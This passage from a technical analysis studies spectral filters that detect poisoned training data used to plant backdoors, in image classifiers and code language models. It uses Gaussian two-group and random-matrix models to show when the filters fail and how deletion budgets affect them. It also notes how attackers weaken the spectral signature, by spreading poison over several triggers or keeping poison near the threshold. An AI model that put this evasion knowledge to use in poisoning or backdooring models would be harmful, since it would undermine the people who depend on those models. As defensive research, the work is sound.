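d² = (ℓ² − 2γ) / ((ℓ + 2γ) ε(1−ε)),

and the BBP threshold rises from √γ to √(2γ).

In a class with as many features as points and ℓ = 1.2, the threshold is 1, so the full data give an overlap of 1/6. With a poisoned fraction of 4.76%, d is then 2.1. Splitting the data raises the threshold to 1.41, which is above ℓ, so both eigenvectors carry asymptotically no information about the poison. In the running example, splitting raises the smallest distance at which the filter works at all from 4.41 to 5.25.

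| Distance between the means | d with v from all points | d with v from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.15 | 2.76 |
| 8 | 6.77 | 5.82 |
| 10 | 9.06 | 8.29 |

Uneven splits reduce d less. If the defender divides the class into ten parts and scores each with an eigenvector from the other nine, d at a distance of 5 falls only to 2.15. Leaving out one point at a time brings d back to 2.41, because removing one point out of 5,250 hardly changes the overlap. By computing 5,250 eigenvectors, the defender could therefore score every point as a fresh one with almost no loss of accuracy, and would get the same gap as the ordinary filter. This makes it less surprising that the two derivations agree.

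Hayase and colleagues tried splitting the data in SPECTRE, their defence against backdoor attacks. SPECTRE projects the representations onto the k directions of greatest variation, then looks for poison in that subspace. They write that, in theory, one should project each half of the data onto directions learned from the other half to avoid overfitting, but this did not improve performance when they tried it. They give no figures, and their experiment uses a whole subspace followed by several further steps, so it is weak evidence about a filter with one eigenvector, though it agrees with the prediction that splitting does not help.

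### Why the overlap alone does not measure accuracy

Since d = β‖Δ‖, a filter with a poor estimate of the direction can still work well if the poisoned group is far enough away. Lee and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 500 features per point and a population eigenvalue of about 93. Over 1,000 runs, the average cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true one was 0.38, an angle of about 67 degrees. Yet the correlation between the scores from the two directions was 0.96 to 0.97.

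That spike was Gaussian, with no groups. If two groups with a poisoned fraction of 4.76% had produced a spike of the same strength, their means would be 45 noise standard deviations apart. With β = 0.38, d would be about 17, so the two groups' scores would hardly overlap. The running example at a distance of 5 has a larger squared overlap, 0.23 compared with 0.15, but its d is only 2.41.

The opposite case occurs when data are plentiful. Suppose half of a class is poisoned, the means are 1 standard deviation apart, and there are 100 points per feature. Then ℓ is 0.25 and the overlap is 0.81, so v points quite closely toward Δ. Even so, d is only 0.90, because the groups are hard to tell apart. The running example at a distance of 4.5 has almost the same d, although its overlap is only 0.04.

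Abbe, Fan and Wang (2020) note in *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering* that, in high-dimensional problems, the scores can reveal the structure of the data consistently even when the estimated directions fail. In the formulas, this can happen when γ grows without limit and ℓ grows faster than √γ but slower than γ. Then β² behaves like ℓ/γ and goes to zero, while α² goes to one. The distance between the means grows fast enough to outweigh the loss of alignment, so d goes to infinity.

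The label overlap α² is a better guide because α² and ε together determine d, but α² alone can also mislead. At α² = 0.21, d is 2.41 if 4.76% of the points are poisoned and 1.03 if half are. A rare label contributes little variance, so its group has to lie further out to produce the same correlation.

A defender knows neither Δ nor the labels and cannot compute d directly. Under the model, however, the top sample eigenvalue determines the spike strength. Lee and colleagues invert the eigenvalue formula, which in the present notation gives

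1 + ℓ = (λ + 1 − γ + √((λ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ))/2.

In the running example, a top eigenvalue of 3.60 yields ℓ = 1.13, and an assumed value of ε then gives d. The estimate of d depends on that assumption: it is 2.41 with ε = 4.76% and 1.71 with ε = 10%. When the spike is close to the threshold, the estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue. If the defender observed 3.65 instead of 3.60, the estimate at ε = 4.76% would rise to 2.88.

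### Exact error rates for clustering

Spectral clustering sorts unlabelled points into groups using the top eigenvectors of a matrix of their similarities. When there are two Gaussian groups and the similarities are inner products, the entries of the top eigenvector are the scores that the spectral filter uses. The theory of clustering errors therefore also applies to filtering errors, although most of it concerns groups of equal size.

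Abbe and colleagues study points of the form ±μ + z, where each sign has probability one half. In the present notation ε is 1/2, Δ is 2μ and ℓ is ‖μ‖². They define the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ‖⁴/(‖μ‖² + p/n) = ℓ²/(ℓ + γ),

and prove that clustering by the sign of the eigenvector's entries misplaces a share of about exp(−SNR/2) of the points. The result holds as SNR grows to infinity, but no faster than log n. No method can achieve a better exponent. If SNR grows much faster than log n, the algorithm labels every point correctly, with a probability that tends to one. Their algorithm sets the diagonal of the similarity matrix to zero, which protects it when some points are noisier than others. In the two-group model all points have nearly the same squared length, so this step makes no difference in the limit.

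The result agrees with the Gaussian scores. For ε = 1/2, a halfway cut has error Φ(−d/2), and

(d/2)² = (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ + γ) = SNR − γ/(ℓ + γ).

The last term is below 1, so it becomes negligible as SNR grows. The Gaussian tail Φ(−d/2) then shrinks at the rate exp(−SNR/2), as it should. For moderate signals, however, this rate is too coarse to predict the error. With as many features as points and means 4 standard deviations apart, SNR is 3.2 and exp(−SNR/2) is 0.20, while the exact limit of the error is 0.042.

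The small difference between (d/2)² and SNR can be understood from how Abbe and colleagues prove their theorem. They show that when the signal is strong, the score of point i is close to the inner product of xᵢ with an average of all the other points, each multiplied by its true sign. Someone who knew every label except the i-th would use this inner product to classify point i. So for strong signals, the eigenvector, which uses no labels, does nearly as well as a method that has all but one of them.

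The same comparison is possible for a small poisoned group. A defender who knew all the other labels would estimate Δ by the difference between the two group averages and project the remaining point on that. The estimation error has squared length γ/(ε(1−ε)), and the standardised gap works out as

d² = ℓ² / ((ℓ + γ) ε(1−ε)).

The expression for the eigenvector differs only by the −γ in the numerator. At a distance of 5 in the running example, the gap is 5 for someone who knows Δ, 3.85 for someone who estimates Δ from labelled points, and 2.41 for the spectral filter. The drop from 5 to 3.85 is due to limited data, and the drop from 3.85 to 2.41 is due to missing labels. At a distance of 10, the last two values are 9.24 and 9.06, so labels would hardly help. At the BBP threshold they are 3.22 and 0, so labelled points still give a usable estimate of Δ but the top eigenvector does not.

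Abbe and colleagues proved their method optimal for two groups of equal size, so the proof does not apply to poisoned data, where the groups are unequal. Their cut-off of zero is also unsuitable. Zero lies halfway between two groups of equal size, but in the running example it is very close to the centre of the clean points. At a distance of 5, removing every point on the poisoned side of zero would catch 99% of the poisoned images but also delete 45% of the clean ones.

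## Precision and recall as the poison signal grows

A filter that deletes every point whose absolute score exceeds a cut-off t can make two kinds of error. It can keep poisoned points, and it can delete clean ones. In the Gaussian model, the standardised gap d and the poisoned fraction ε determine how often it does each. Measure the scores in units of their standard deviation within a group, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Clean scores then have mean −εd, poisoned scores have mean (1−ε)d, and both have variance 1, so

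recall = Φ((1−ε)d − t) + Φ(−(1−ε)d − t)

false-positive rate = Φ(εd − t) + Φ(−εd − t).

The false-positive rate is the share of clean points that the filter deletes. Each formula has two terms because the filter deletes points at both ends of the axis. Almost all the poisoned points it deletes are at the poisoned end, while the clean points it deletes are at both ends, with slightly more at the end away from the poison.

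Precision also depends on the size of each group. Out of all the points, the filter deletes a share ε × recall that is poisoned and a share (1−ε) × false-positive rate that is clean. Therefore

precision = ε·recall / (ε·recall + (1−ε)·false-positive rate).

The poisoned fraction is the base rate, so it affects precision even when the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an example with one positive case for every 100 negatives. A detector that finds every positive and wrongly flags only 1% of the negatives has a precision of 50%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of 20 cases. In both, a classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. Its precision is 60% when the set has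 ten positives and 33% when it has five.

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this relation to predict how a given classifier's precision changes with the ratio of positives to negatives, while its recall stays the same. For a spectral filter, changing the poisoned fraction also changes the classifier, because both the eigenvector and d depend on ε.

A defender usually fixes the number of deletions and lets the cut-off follow from it. With a removal budget k, t is the solution of

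ε·recall + (1−ε)·false-positive rate = kε,

and precision equals recall divided by k. The calculations below use k = 1.5.

### A worked example with as many features as points

Consider a class of 4,000 points with 4,000 features each. The attacker has poisoned 200 of the points, so ε is 5%, and the filter deletes 300, or 7.5% of the class. With p = n the aspect ratio is 1, and the general formula for the gap simplifies to

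d² = (ℓ−1)/(ε(1−ε)) = (ℓ−1)/0.0475.

At a spike strength of 1.2, d² is 4.21 and d is 2.05. The mean poisoned score is then 1.949 and the mean clean score is −0.103. A numerical search shows that a cut-off of 1.948 deletes 7.5% of the points:

recall = Φ(1.949 − 1.948) + Φ(−1.949 − 1.948) = 0.50

false-positive rate = Φ(0.103 − 1.948) + Φ(−0.103 − 1.948) = 0.053

precision = 0.05 × 0.50 / 0.075 = 0.33.

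The cut-off falls almost exactly on the poisoned mean, so the filter catches half of the poisoned points. It deletes 100 poisoned points and 200 clean ones. The same calculation for other spike strengths gives the following results.

| ℓ | Distance between the means | β² | d | Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Poisoned points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.59 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 7.5% | 5% | 185 |
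| 1.05 | 4.70 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.82 | 20% | 13% | 160 |
| 1.2 | 5.03 | 0.17 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 50% | 33% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 5.62 | 0.33 | 3.24 | 2.13 | 83% | 55% | 34 |
| 2 | 6.49 | 0.50 | 4.59 | 2.26 | 98% | 65% | 4 |

At ℓ = 1, the BBP threshold, the filter does no better than random deletion. Recall rises quickly above the threshold. At ℓ = 2, the eigenvector is still 45 degrees from the separation vector, but the filter misses only four of the 200 poisoned points. It also deletes 104 clean points, 100 of which are unavoidable with this budget.

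Precision is still low at ℓ = 1.2, although the scores separate the groups fairly well, because the base rate of poisoned points is low. A randomly chosen poisoned point has a higher signed score than a randomly chosen clean one with probability Φ(d/√2), which is 0.93. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve, a plot of recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. Researchers often summarize a classifier's accuracy by this area, which is high here even though two thirds of the points that the filter deletes are clean. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against judging classifiers by their ROC curves for this reason when positive cases are rare.

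A filter with high recall can still leave enough poisoned points to install the backdoor again. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) compared several measures of filter accuracy with the attack's success rate after filtering. For models of program code, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, recall had almost no correlation with the attack's success. The share of the remaining points that are clean was generally a better guide. In the worked example, this share is 99.1% at ℓ = 1.5, but the class still contains 34 poisoned points, and the Gaussian model cannot predict whether that is enough to install the backdoor.

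In *Two-way kernel matrix puncturing*, Couillet, Chatelain and Le Bihan (2021) tested the same Gaussian calculation for two groups of equal size. The paper studies how to save computation by setting random entries of the data, and of the matrix of inner products between points, to zero. If nothing is set to zero and p = n, their formula gives Φ(−√(ℓ−1)) as the share of points misplaced when they are grouped by the sign of their eigenvector entries. This agrees with the expression for d, since d/2 equals √(ℓ−1) when ε is one half.

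In simulations with p = n = 4,000 and p = n = 8,000, the error rates fitted the theory very well unless nearly all the entries were set to zero. Another test clustered computer-generated pictures of cats and dogs, using 4,096 features from a trained image network. The noise eigenvalues spread far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur interval, but the predictions for the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector were still accurate, and clustering misplaced only 0.4% of the pictures. This is encouraging, since spectral filters work on similar features. However, the groups in these tests were of equal size, and the cats and dogs were easy to separate, so the tests provide little evidence about a small poisoned group near the threshold.

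### What the filter would achieve if it knew the direction

For a defender who knows the separation vector Δ, the standardised gap is the full distance between the two means, which is 1/√0.0475, or 4.59, at the threshold in the worked example. Deleting the 300 points with the highest absolute scores along Δ would remove 98% of the poison with 65% precision. The eigenvector filter removes 7.5% of the same poison with 5% precision.

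The poisoned points are therefore easy to recognise along the right direction, and the filter fails because it cannot find that direction. With p = n, the cost of having to find it takes a simple form:

d² = ‖Δ‖² − 1/(ε(1−ε)).

The subtracted term, 21.05 in this example, is the square of the threshold distance. The eigenvector filter needs a distance of 6.49 (the last row of the table) to match the known-direction filter at 4.59. The known-direction filter reaches 50% recall at a distance of 2.05, where ℓ is 0.2. Poison between 2.05 and 4.59 standard deviations away is therefore at least partly separable, but in the limit the top eigenvector carries no information about it.

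Labelled points would still give a usable estimate of Δ at the threshold. With 4,000 labelled points, the gap would be 3.24, and deleting 300 points from only the poisoned end would give a recall of about 92%.

*Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019) shows that, for two groups of equal size, no algorithm can find the direction without labels at or below the threshold. Lelarge and Miolane calculate the lowest error that any method can achieve when it classifies a new point, given a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. Their group centres are plus and minus a unit vector and the noise has variance σ², so ℓ is 1/σ² in the present notation. With p = n and ℓ = 1, the lowest error is 16% for someone who knows the centres and 24% for someone who has all the labels, while no method without labels does better than guessing.

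At the threshold, knowing the direction of Δ helps a defender more when the poison is rarer. If the clean and poisoned groups are equal in size, their means are 2 standard deviations apart, so even a defender who knew the direction would make many mistakes. With 5% poison, the means are 4.59 standard deviations apart, and the groups hardly overlap along Δ. The optimality result does not extend to unequal groups, so a method that uses more than the covariance might still find some poison that the eigenvector misses.

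Lelarge and Miolane also find that a few labels help most near the threshold. At ℓ = 1.11 with p = n, the first few labelled points reduce the error sharply and later ones reduce it much less. Far below the threshold, the unlabelled points add little to what the labelled ones provide. Well above it, labels are hardly necessary. A defender who can inspect some images by hand would therefore benefit most when the spike's strength is close to the threshold.

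### Rarer poison

At a fixed aspect ratio, a smaller poisoned fraction requires a larger distance to reach the threshold. When p = n, the threshold distance is 1/√(ε(1−ε)), which grows from 4.59 at ε = 5% to 14.18 at ε = 0.5%. Each poisoned point adds to the variance along Δ in proportion to the square of its distance, so a tenth as many points must each be about three times as far away to have the same total effect.

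Once the spike passes the threshold, however, rare poison quickly becomes easy to remove. At ε = 0.5%, with 0.75% of the points deleted, recall is about 62% at ℓ = 1.05 and above 99% at ℓ = 1.2. The corresponding values at ε = 5% are 20% and 50%. The overlap β² is the same for both values of ε (0.05 at ℓ = 1.05 and 0.17 at ℓ = 1.2), so the eigenvector is no better aligned with the rarer poison. Recall is higher for the rarer poison because its distance ‖Δ‖ is about three times as large, which makes the gap d = β‖Δ‖ about three times as large too.

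A smaller deletion budget hurts the filter only slightly. The filter has to use a higher cut-off so that it deletes fewer clean points, but because Gaussian tails are thin, the cut-off at ℓ = 1.05 rises only from 1.82 to 2.85, while the gap rises from 1.03 to 3.17.

The next table gives the distances at which the filter reaches 50% and 95% recall when p = n and it deletes 1.5 times as many points as are poisoned.

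| Poisoned fraction | Threshold distance | Distance for 50% recall | Distance for 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 5.03 | 6.14 |
| 1% | 10.05 | 10.38 | 11.00 |
| 0.5% | 14.18 | 14.46 | 14.92 |

At ε = 5%, the filter goes from useless to 95% recall as the distance between the means grows by 1.55 standard deviations. At ε = 0.5%, the same change takes only 0.75. The transition is more abrupt at the smaller ε because d² = ‖Δ‖² − 1/(ε(1−ε)), so the same increase in distance adds more to d² when the threshold distance is larger. Moving the means one standard deviation beyond the threshold adds 10.2 to d² at ε = 5%, where the threshold distance is 4.59, and 29.4 at ε = 0.5%, where it is 14.18. The gap d is then 3.2 in the first case and 5.4 in the second.

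These values are limits for very large classes. In a class of 4,000 points, a poisoned fraction of 0.5% means 20 poisoned points, which is fewer than √n = 63. The proof that scores are Gaussian requires many more than √n. At the same fraction, a class of one million points would contain 5,000 poisoned points, five times √n. The transition is more gradual in smaller classes than in the limit.

The guarantee in Tran and colleagues depends on rarity in the same way. For an infinite population with noise variance of at most 1 in every direction, they show that the two groups are spectrally separable, with both error rates below ε, if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6/ε. This requires a distance of 11.0 at ε = 5% and 34.6 at ε = 0.5%. In the Gaussian model with p = n, the sample eigenvector achieves error rates below ε at smaller distances, about 6.0 and 15.2 respectively.

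Much of the difference comes from the tails of the noise. Tran and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance and guarantees that at most 1/t² of a group lies more than t standard deviations from its mean. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, they need a cut-off of about 4.5 standard deviations from the clean mean, while 2 is enough for Gaussian scores. The abrupt transition in the table depends on thin tails. Heavy-tailed noise could make rare poison hard to isolate even along a known direction, because the Chebyshev cut-off grows like 1/√ε.

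In practice an attacker may leave the distance roughly unchanged and add more poison, which strengthens the spike as long as the poison is a minority. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested the filter on attacks that don't use an explicit trigger such as a fixed word or piece of dead code. The filter separated poisoned from clean examples better as the share of poison rose, as the model predicts. But its best F1 score was only 0.34, with 20% poison and the code model CodeT5+. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so at least one of them was 0.34 or lower.

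The representations from another model, CodeBERT, separated the two groups poorly, and the paper concludes that more poison cannot help in that case. The two-group model has a similar limit. When p = n, a distance below 2 keeps the spike under the threshold at every poisoned fraction, because ε(1−ε) is never larger than 1/4. The paper does not report distances in units of the noise, so this is only a possible explanation for the CodeBERT result.

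### Signed and absolute scores

Filtering by absolute score wastes deletions on the clean end of the axis. In the worked example at ℓ = 1.2, about 124 of the 300 deleted points come from that end, and practically none of them are poisoned. A defender who knew which end held the poison could use signed scores and make all 300 deletions there. The cut-off would fall from 1.95 to 1.59, and the filter would remove 128 poisoned points instead of 100. This would raise recall from 50% to 64% and precision from 33% to 43%.

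| ℓ, with ε = 5% and p = n | Recall with absolute scores | Recall with signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20% | 31% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.6% |

The gain from signed scores is largest, in percentage points, at intermediate spike strengths. It is smaller for rare poison, where the cut-off lies further out in the tail. At ε = 0.5% and ℓ = 1.05, signed scores raise recall from 62% to 70%.

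Signed scoring requires the defender to choose one end of the eigenvector, because the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. At ℓ = 1.2, choosing the wrong end reduces recall to about 0.03%. Choosing at random gives an average recall of 32%, compared with 50% for absolute scores. Signed scoring therefore has higher average recall only if the defender picks the correct end more than about 78% of the time.

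The shape of the score distribution can identify the correct end. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a longer tail on the right. A small poisoned group far to the right of a large clean group creates such a tail. In the Gaussian model, the noise is symmetric and contributes nothing to the average cube, so only the labels matter:

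skewness = α³(1−2ε)/√(ε(1−ε)),

if v points toward the poison. Here α² is the label overlap. If v points the other way, the skewness has the same size but is negative. The defender can calculate the skewness of the scores, reverse v if the result is negative, and delete the highest scores.

In the worked example, the skewness at ℓ = 1.2 is 0.28. With 4,000 Gaussian scores, the standard error of the skewness is about √(6/4,000), or 0.039. The skewness is about seven times as large, so the defender would almost never choose the wrong end. At ℓ = 1.05 the skewness is only 0.043, and its sign would be correct about 87% of the time. Average recall would then be about 27%, compared with 20% when filtering by absolute scores.

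Skewness can also help find the direction itself. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) studies a method that searches for the projection with the largest squared skewness. For two Gaussian groups of unequal size with the same covariance, this projection best separates the groups. When the groups are equal in size, every projection has zero skewness, so the method fails.

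Squared skewness still doesn't determine the sign of the direction. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2025) analyses an estimator that does. It rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction, multiplies each centred point by its squared length, averages the results, and then undoes the rescaling. The resulting vector points from the larger group toward the smaller one, and its length is proportional to the difference between the two groups' shares of the data.

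Neither method is an obvious replacement for the eigenvector in the worked example. Both papers keep the number of features fixed while the number of points grows. The estimation error of the averaged vector contains a term that increases with the number of features. The rescaling also requires the inverse of the sample covariance, which does not exist for 4,000 centred points with 4,000 features. Choosing the sign of an eigenvector is much easier, because it requires only one number calculated from the scores.

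The sign rule relies on the clean group being symmetric. A real class may contain a small cluster of unusual but clean images, which could produce a longer tail than the poison. The defender would then delete from the wrong end and miss nearly all the poison, whereas filtering by absolute score would still remove some of it. The rule also requires poison to be the minority. At ε = 1/2 the skewness is zero, and above 1/2 it points toward the clean images.

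## What removing 1.5ε of the data does

A spectral filter ranks the points of a class, and the defender chooses how many to delete, usually 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned points. Deleting this many caps the filter's precision even if the ranking is perfect, and it leaves more poison behind if the assumed number is too low.

### Precision equals recall divided by the budget

Take a class of n points, εn of them poisoned, and a filter that deletes kεn points. If its recall is R, it deletes Rεn poisoned points, so

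precision = Rεn/(kεn) = R/k.

This calculation does not use the scores, so the identity holds for any method that deletes a fixed number of points, including random deletion. Recall cannot exceed 1, so precision cannot exceed 1/k, which is two thirds at k = 1.5.

The filter deletes (k − R)εn clean points. At k = 1.5, a filter with perfect recall deletes half as many clean points as there were poisoned ones, and a filter that misses all the poison deletes three times as many clean points as the perfect one. In the class of 4,000 points with 200 poisoned ones, the filter deletes between 100 and 300 clean points, or 2.6% to 7.9% of the clean data.

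The budget also ties recall to the share of the remaining points that are clean:

clean share after filtering = 1 − (1−R)ε/(1−kε).

For fixed ε and k, higher recall means higher precision and cleaner remaining data, so the three measures rank filters in the same order. They can disagree only when a comparison mixes poisoned fractions or budgets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* mixed both when it found that the clean share of the remaining data predicted the attack's success better than recall did. With 15% of the data deleted, a filter that misses all the poison at a poisoning rate of 1% leaves data that are 98.8% clean, while one that finds 80% of the poison at a rate of 10% leaves data that are 97.6% clean. The clean share can therefore partly reflect the poisoning rate. But that does not explain its advantage over recall, which was even larger within the experiments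 at 5% and within those at 10% than across all experiments.

### The origin of the factor and what it guarantees

Tran and colleagues introduced the factor 1.5 in the deletion step of their algorithm, without deriving it. Their theoretical discussion suggests a smaller factor. They write that if the two groups are spectrally separable, deleting the ε-fraction of points with the largest scores is essentially guaranteed to remove all the poison. Hayase and colleagues also used 1.5 for all three defences they compared.

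The definition of separability does not support such a strong guarantee. It only requires a cut-off that misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. Almost ε(1−ε)n clean points may therefore lie above the cut-off, nearly as many as the poisoned points in the class. The definition also does not constrain the order of the points above the cut-off. In the worst case, all those clean points score higher than every poisoned point, and the filter deletes them first.

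- A budget of εn then leaves only ε²n deletions for poisoned points, so recall is just ε.
- A budget of 1.5εn leaves (0.5 + ε)εn deletions for poisoned points, so recall is 0.5 + ε, provided ε is below one quarter.
- A budget of 2εn is larger than the number of points above the cut-off, so the filter deletes all of them and recall is at least 1 − ε.

At ε = 5%, the common rule therefore guarantees a recall of only 55%, while a budget of 2 guarantees 95%.

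Gaussian scores do much better than this worst case. With p = n and ε = 5%, the groups become separable at a distance of about 6.0, where some cut-off misplaces 5% of each group. The next table compares the guarantee with the recall of the absolute score at that distance.

| Budget k | Recall guaranteed by separability | Recall with Gaussian scores | Precision with Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|
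| 1 | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 92% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 48% |

The difference comes from the order of the points above the cut-off. A Gaussian tail falls quickly, so most clean points above the cut-off are only just above it, while a typical poisoned point is well above it.

The filter removes 0.5εn more points than were poisoned, so recall is perfect if at most 0.5εn clean points score higher than the lowest-scoring poisoned point. At ε = 5%, that is 2.6% of the clean data.

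The value of the extra deletions depends on the spike strength. In the example with p = n, at ℓ = 2, raising the budget from ε to 1.5ε increases recall from 92% to 98%, and raising it to 2ε adds one more percentage point. At ℓ = 1.2, the same increases raise recall from 41% to 50% and then to 56%. The last step, from 1.5ε to 2ε, deletes 100 more points, of which only 13 are poisoned. No moderate budget can make up for the poor ranking at this spike strength.

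Hayase and colleagues tested how sensitive SPECTRE is to the budget. They used three attacks, with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images and one, two and three trigger pixels respectively. Spreading the poison over several triggers weakens its spectral signature. In all three attacks, the share of poison removed changed little once the number of deletions had passed the number of poisoned images. A budget of ε would therefore have removed almost as much poison as 1.5ε.

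This is what the Gaussian model predicts for well-separated scores. But SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance and rescales the data before scoring, so the plot does not show that the plain filter is equally insensitive. SPECTRE also needs ε for its covariance estimate, so a wrong value could do damage that a plot of the number of deletions would not show.

### A wrong guess of ε

Tran and colleagues define the input to their algorithm as an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. If the defender assumes a fraction ε̂ and the true fraction is ε, the actual budget is

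k = 1.5 · ε̂/ε.

Full recall requires k to be at least 1, so it is possible only if ε̂ is at least two thirds of ε. Overestimating ε lowers the precision ceiling, which is (2/3)·ε/ε̂. The ceiling is 67% when ε̂ equals ε and 33% when ε̂ is twice ε.

The following results are for the class of 4,000 points with 200 poisoned ones, at a spike strength of 1.5. The filter uses absolute scores.

| Assumed ε | Points deleted | Recall | Precision | Poisoned points left | Clean points lost |
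|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 150 | 63% | 84% | 75 | 25 |
| 3.3% | 200 | 73% | 73% | 55 | 55 |
| 5% (correct) | 300 | 83% | 55% | 34 | 134 |
| 10% | 600 | 93% | 31% | 14 | 414 |
| 15% | 900 | 96% | 21% | 8 | 708 |

Overestimating ε removes more poisoned points, but it also removes more clean points for each poisoned one. Raising the guess from 5% to 10% removes 20 more poisoned points and 280 more clean ones.

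Some experimenters fix the share of data to delete without stating a guess for ε. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* used what it describes as the filter's default threshold, the 85th percentile of the scores. Deleting the top 15% amounts to assuming that ε is 10%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* also used fixed deletions, of 10% or 15%, because defenders are unlikely to know the poisoning rate. If the true rate is 1%, deleting 15% is a budget of 15 times the number of poisoned examples, so precision is at most 6.7%.

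The same study suggests that deleting extra examples can be worthwhile. Averaged over all settings, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time after 10% of the data was deleted and 67% of the time after 15% was deleted, although deleting 10% worked better in some settings. The models' performance on their ordinary task, summarizing program code, changed little. Losing clean examples apparently did little harm there, which favours a high guess. It could matter more for a small data set, or one with rare but important examples.

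*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) goes further and argues that users can hardly choose a threshold without prior knowledge such as the poisoning ratio, so it aims for a method that needs none. Under the two-group model, however, the scores contain some information about ε, which makes choosing a threshold less difficult than the paper suggests.

### Filtering every class

The two-thirds ceiling assumes that the defender filters only the poisoned class. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues loops over every label, because the defender does not know which one the attacker has targeted. If there are C classes and the filter deletes 1.5 times the number of poisoned points from each, precision over the whole training set cannot exceed

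1/(1.5C) = 2/(3C).

The ceiling is 6.7% with ten classes and 0.67% with a hundred. Recall stays the same, because deletions in the other classes don't affect it.

In an unpoisoned class, the filter removes the images at both ends of the main direction of variation, so the deleted images are not a random sample and may include unusual but valid examples. Tran and colleagues report accuracies from 92% to slightly above 93% on clean CIFAR-10 test images, both before filtering and after retraining. If they ran the loop over all ten classes, as the algorithm prescribes, losing several thousand clean images did not visibly reduce overall accuracy.

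*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* told the filter which class contained the poison, and notes that this favours the defence. Hayase and colleagues instead added a step that identifies the target class from the data:

1. For each class, run SPECTRE with a range of values for the number of principal directions it keeps. Each run sets aside the usual 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned points.
2. Compute the covariance of the points that remain, and use it to rescale the whole class so that the remaining points have variance 1 in every direction.
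3. Compute an outlier score for every point in the class, including those set aside, and take the average.
4. Select the class with the highest average.

If a run has set aside the poison, the covariance in step 2 describes mainly clean data, so the poisoned points lie far out after rescaling and raise the average. If the run has missed the poison, the covariance still includes the poison's variance, and rescaling shrinks that variance. An unpoisoned class has no such group of points. The outlier score gives more weight to directions of large variance without relying entirely on the top one.

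Hayase and colleagues ran this procedure on every attack that succeeded on more than 33% of triggered test images, and it found the correct class each time. They could then make all their deletions in that class, which raises the precision ceiling back to two thirds. The procedure always returns exactly one class, so it does not test whether the training set is poisoned, and it would miss the second target of an attacker who used two. It still requires an assumed ε.

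### Estimating the spike and the poisoned fraction

A defender who accepts the two-group model can estimate ε and choose the cut-off from the data. The top sample eigenvalue λ gives the spike strength, and the skewness of the scores then gives ε.

The model assumes noise of variance 1, so the eigenvalues need rescaling first. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance add up to the total variance, which is almost all noise when there are thousands of features, so Lee and colleagues start by dividing every eigenvalue by the average. Since spikes raise that average slightly, they estimate the spikes, correct the average and repeat until the result stops changing. Baik and Silverstein had suggested picking out the large eigenvalues from a plot and using the rest to estimate the noise. Lee and colleagues point out that real data may show no clear gap between the large eigenvalues and the rest.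 There is also no clear gap when poison is only just above the threshold.

After rescaling, the defender can use the inverse of the eigenvalue formula, here solved for ℓ itself:

ℓ = (λ − 1 − γ + √((λ − 1 − γ)² − 4γ))/2.

The expression under the root is negative whenever λ lies inside the noise interval, so the formula gives no estimate unless an eigenvalue lies outside that interval. In the example with p = n and ℓ = 1.5, the eigenvalue is 4.17 and the formula returns 1.5. The overlap β² and the label overlap α² can be computed from ℓ and γ, and both equal one third here.

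The eigenvalue determines only the product ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². A spike strength of 1.5 could come from 5% poison at a distance of 5.6 standard deviations, 1% at 12.3, or two equal groups 2.4 apart. All three have the same top eigenvalue and the same overlap, but require very different numbers of deletions.

The scores have different shapes in the three cases. If the eigenvector points toward the poison, their skewness is α³(1−2ε)/√(ε(1−ε)). Let c be the absolute value of the measured skewness divided by α³. Squaring gives

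c² = (1−2ε)²/(ε(1−ε)) = 1/(ε(1−ε)) − 4,

and the solution below one half is

ε = ½(1 − c/√(c² + 4)).

The distance follows from ‖Δ‖² = ℓ(c² + 4). In the example, the skewness is 0.795 and α³ is 0.192, so c is 4.13. The formulas give ε = 5% and a distance of 5.6.

The defender now has estimates for both Gaussian groups and can calculate the probability that a point with a given score is poisoned. With signed scores, a point is more likely to be poisoned than clean if it lies more than

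d/2 + ln((1−ε)/ε)/d

standard deviations above the clean mean. The first term is halfway between the groups. The second moves the cut-off away from the clean group because clean points are more common.

At ℓ = 1.5, where d is 3.24, this cut-off is 2.53. The filter then deletes 174 points, about 152 of them poisoned, for a recall of 76% and a precision of 88%. A defender who considers a surviving poisoned point w times as harmful as a lost clean point should lower the cut-off by ln(w)/d. With w = 10, the filter deletes 315 points, about 185 of them poisoned. The common rule with absolute scores catches 166 poisoned points when it deletes 300. Most of this improvement comes from using signed scores, not from the 15 extra deletions.

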